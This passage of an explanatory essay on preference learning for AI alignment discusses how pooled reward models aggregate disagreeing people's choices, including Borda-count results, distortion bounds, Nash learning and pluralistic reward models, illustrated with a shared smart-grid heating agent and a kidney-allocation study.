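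This is awkward for methods that choose the most informative questions, because those questions are often close calls, where people's answers are least stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit of choosing questions this way depends on how much a person's answers vary and on the model's assumptions about moral preferences.

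### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each person discussed which features of a patient matter, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' hard questions, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

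Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The importance of one feature could also depend on another. For example, dependents might matter only if they were young. A weighted sum of the original features can't represent such rules. Many participants said that weighing features described their approach best, but none of them could give precise weights.

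Four people changed their minds about a feature while explaining their choices. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change those judgements.

The interviews are good evidence that a sensible person's rule can be more complicated than the standard models allow. But twenty interviews can't show how common each way of thinking is, and people's explanations may not match how they decided. Seventeen participants wanted AI used cautiously in kidney allocation, with substantial human oversight.

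### Preferences made on the spot

People may also form a preference while answering a question. *MixDPO* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic for the finding that preferences depend on context and often aren't fixed. Slovic called such preferences constructed. On this view, a person works out what she wants when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes by how many people would die, 22% chose the certain one.

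An observer who assumes a stable preference lies behind a biased answer can try to correct the bias. But if the wording created the preference, there is no undistorted answer to recover. The experiment alone can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to show people both versions, point out that they are equivalent, and ask which answer they stand by.

The same problem could arise with questions about heating a house. "Would you accept a cooler living room to save two kilos of carbon?" and "Would you emit two more kilos of carbon for a warmer living room?" offer the same two options but imply different defaults. The available answers also matter. In the kidney study, including a coin flip as an option changed the balance of choices between the two patients.

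Chaput and colleagues welcome questions that shape users' preferences to some extent, since they want the smart-grid agent to make users think again. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest that discussion could be desirable if it leads to a better account of people's final preferences. But the smart-grid agent would store an answer in the same way whether the user had thought it through or the order of the bar charts had suggested it.

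### Many people, one reward

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward. Suppose 100 residents of an apartment block share one heating system. Sixty rank full heating (A) first, partial heating (B) second and waiting (C) last, and the other 40 rank them in reverse. If every resident compares every pair, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60 to 40. The best-fitting rewards at β = 1 are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. A hundred residents who all slightly preferred A and often made mistakes would produce much the same rewards. An agent that maximises the pooled reward will heat fully every evening, so 40 people will always get their last choice.

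Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If developers compare all pairs equally often and each option can have any reward, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when, for every option a,

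Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b)

Here P(a over b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and both sums run over all the options b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual number of wins. Since the left side rises with r(a), an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

Borda count doesn't always agree with the majority or with the average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, shown here for 100 people. Each number in the first three rows is what an option is worth to one person in that group.

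| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Group of 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Group of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of votes won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X beats both Y and Z by 60 votes to 40, and its average value is more than twice that of Y. But Y beats Z by 90 to 10, which gives Y the highest Borda count. The fitted rewards are 1.17 for Y, 1.03 for X and 0 for Z, so an agent would choose Y.

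Small changes in the procedure change the winner. X would win if Z were not on the list. X would also win if 11 of the 60 people who like it best falsely said that they prefer Z to Y, so people have a reason to misreport. Many developers record only the majority's answer for each pair before fitting the reward. This step can decide whose preferences count, even though it looks like removing noise from the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that it replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. X wins both of its contests, so it would win under the Copeland rule.

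Borda count also has the advantage of favouring options that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which would often be sensible in a shared building. Critics answer that it can favour bland options. It also gives little weight to strong preferences. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most users a minor annoyance, but a few miss information they badly need.

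No other way of fitting the comparisons would fully solve this. Suppose an option, compared with doing nothing, is worth 3 to half of one population and −1 to the other half. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both populations would split evenly between the option and doing nothing, but its average effect is positive in the first and negative in the second.

### What pooling can cost

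Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value pooling can lose. They assumed that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own values, which lie between 0 and 1. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst possible population. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

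(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with an unlimited number of people. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get about 40% of the value they could have had.

Fitting one reward can do worse, with a distortion at least about twice this limit for large β. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers also keep the policy close to the original model, as they usually do, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper bound. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem in this analysis. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that typical losses are so large.

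Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion for large β. It searches for the policy that does best in pairwise votes against its toughest opponent, without fitting a reward. In the example above, that policy would always choose X, because X beats every other option.

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose a third of the residents rank the options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every resident has a complete ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A fitted reward would score all three options equally, while Nash learning would choose each a third of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that, if annotators' preferences can take any form,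 the chance of such a cycle approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows.

Modeling the reward as a weighted sum of features can add further errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that fitting such a reward to comparisons can reverse a preference that everyone shares. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that the fitted reward can also contradict a majority. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that giving some comparisons more weight in the loss can prevent both errors.

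### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without showing in the training data which standard applied to which comparison. A single reward fitted to all the data scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Rating each response by a value near the bottom of its range cut this rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end of the range, since rating responses by the average of the range gave a rate of 32.1%.

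Other methods are meant to find out who disagrees with whom, which is difficult with pairwise comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that such comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three options are needed. For example, if 50 people rank the options A, B, C and 50 rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as if everyone had answered at random. Full rankings would show that B always comes second.

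It also helps to record who gave each answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few shared reward functions and separate weights on them for each annotator. The residents could share one reward function for warmth and another for low emissions, and each resident would need only two weights. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to represent a population's rankings with a small set of reward functions, so that large groups get more of them than small ones. One strong form of proportionality is impossible in general, but the paper proves that it is achievable when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order for everyone, such as from coldest to warmest, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Somebody still has to decide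 which reward function applies on a given evening, because the residents share one heating system.

The smart-grid system avoids pooling by giving each building its own agent, but the households still share one grid. If the local battery holds 600 watt-hours and two agents each request 400, the split depends on how the simulator handles competing requests and how strongly each agent responds to the equity judge. The designers chose both, so the users' answers don't determine who gets the energy, and no user is asked how the group should share it.

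### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that matching preferences would be the wrong aim even if preferences were easy to measure. A ranking of options leaves out what a value such as fairness means to someone, and a utility function assumes that values can always be traded off against one another. Rational choice theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role. *Position* (2026) summarises this as "contractualist alignment", in which everyone affected negotiates the standards.

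For a heating agent, the standards might include keeping a baby's room above 16 degrees and leaving enough energy for a neighbour's medical equipment, whatever the user prefers. *Position* calls for a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. The kidney studies give this some support, since few people would want a hospital to follow whatever the majority said on a given day.

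Defenders of preferences can accept that recorded choices are a poor target. The economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own preferences, but he meant the ones they would have if they were well informed and thought carefully. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy. This answers many of the objections, but nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and a system that relies on estimates of them could overrule what people say.

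Relying on preferences also limits the power of whoever writes the standards. If the occupant likes sleeping in a cold room, she shouldn't need a committee's permission. Negotiated standards still depend on preferences, because people negotiate over what they want, and their views may conflict or form a cycle, like those of the residents. A reasonable arrangement would use standards for what people owe each other and preferences for the rest. In the smart-grid system, the neighbours would negotiate the rules of the equity judge, and each household would keep control of its own thermostat.
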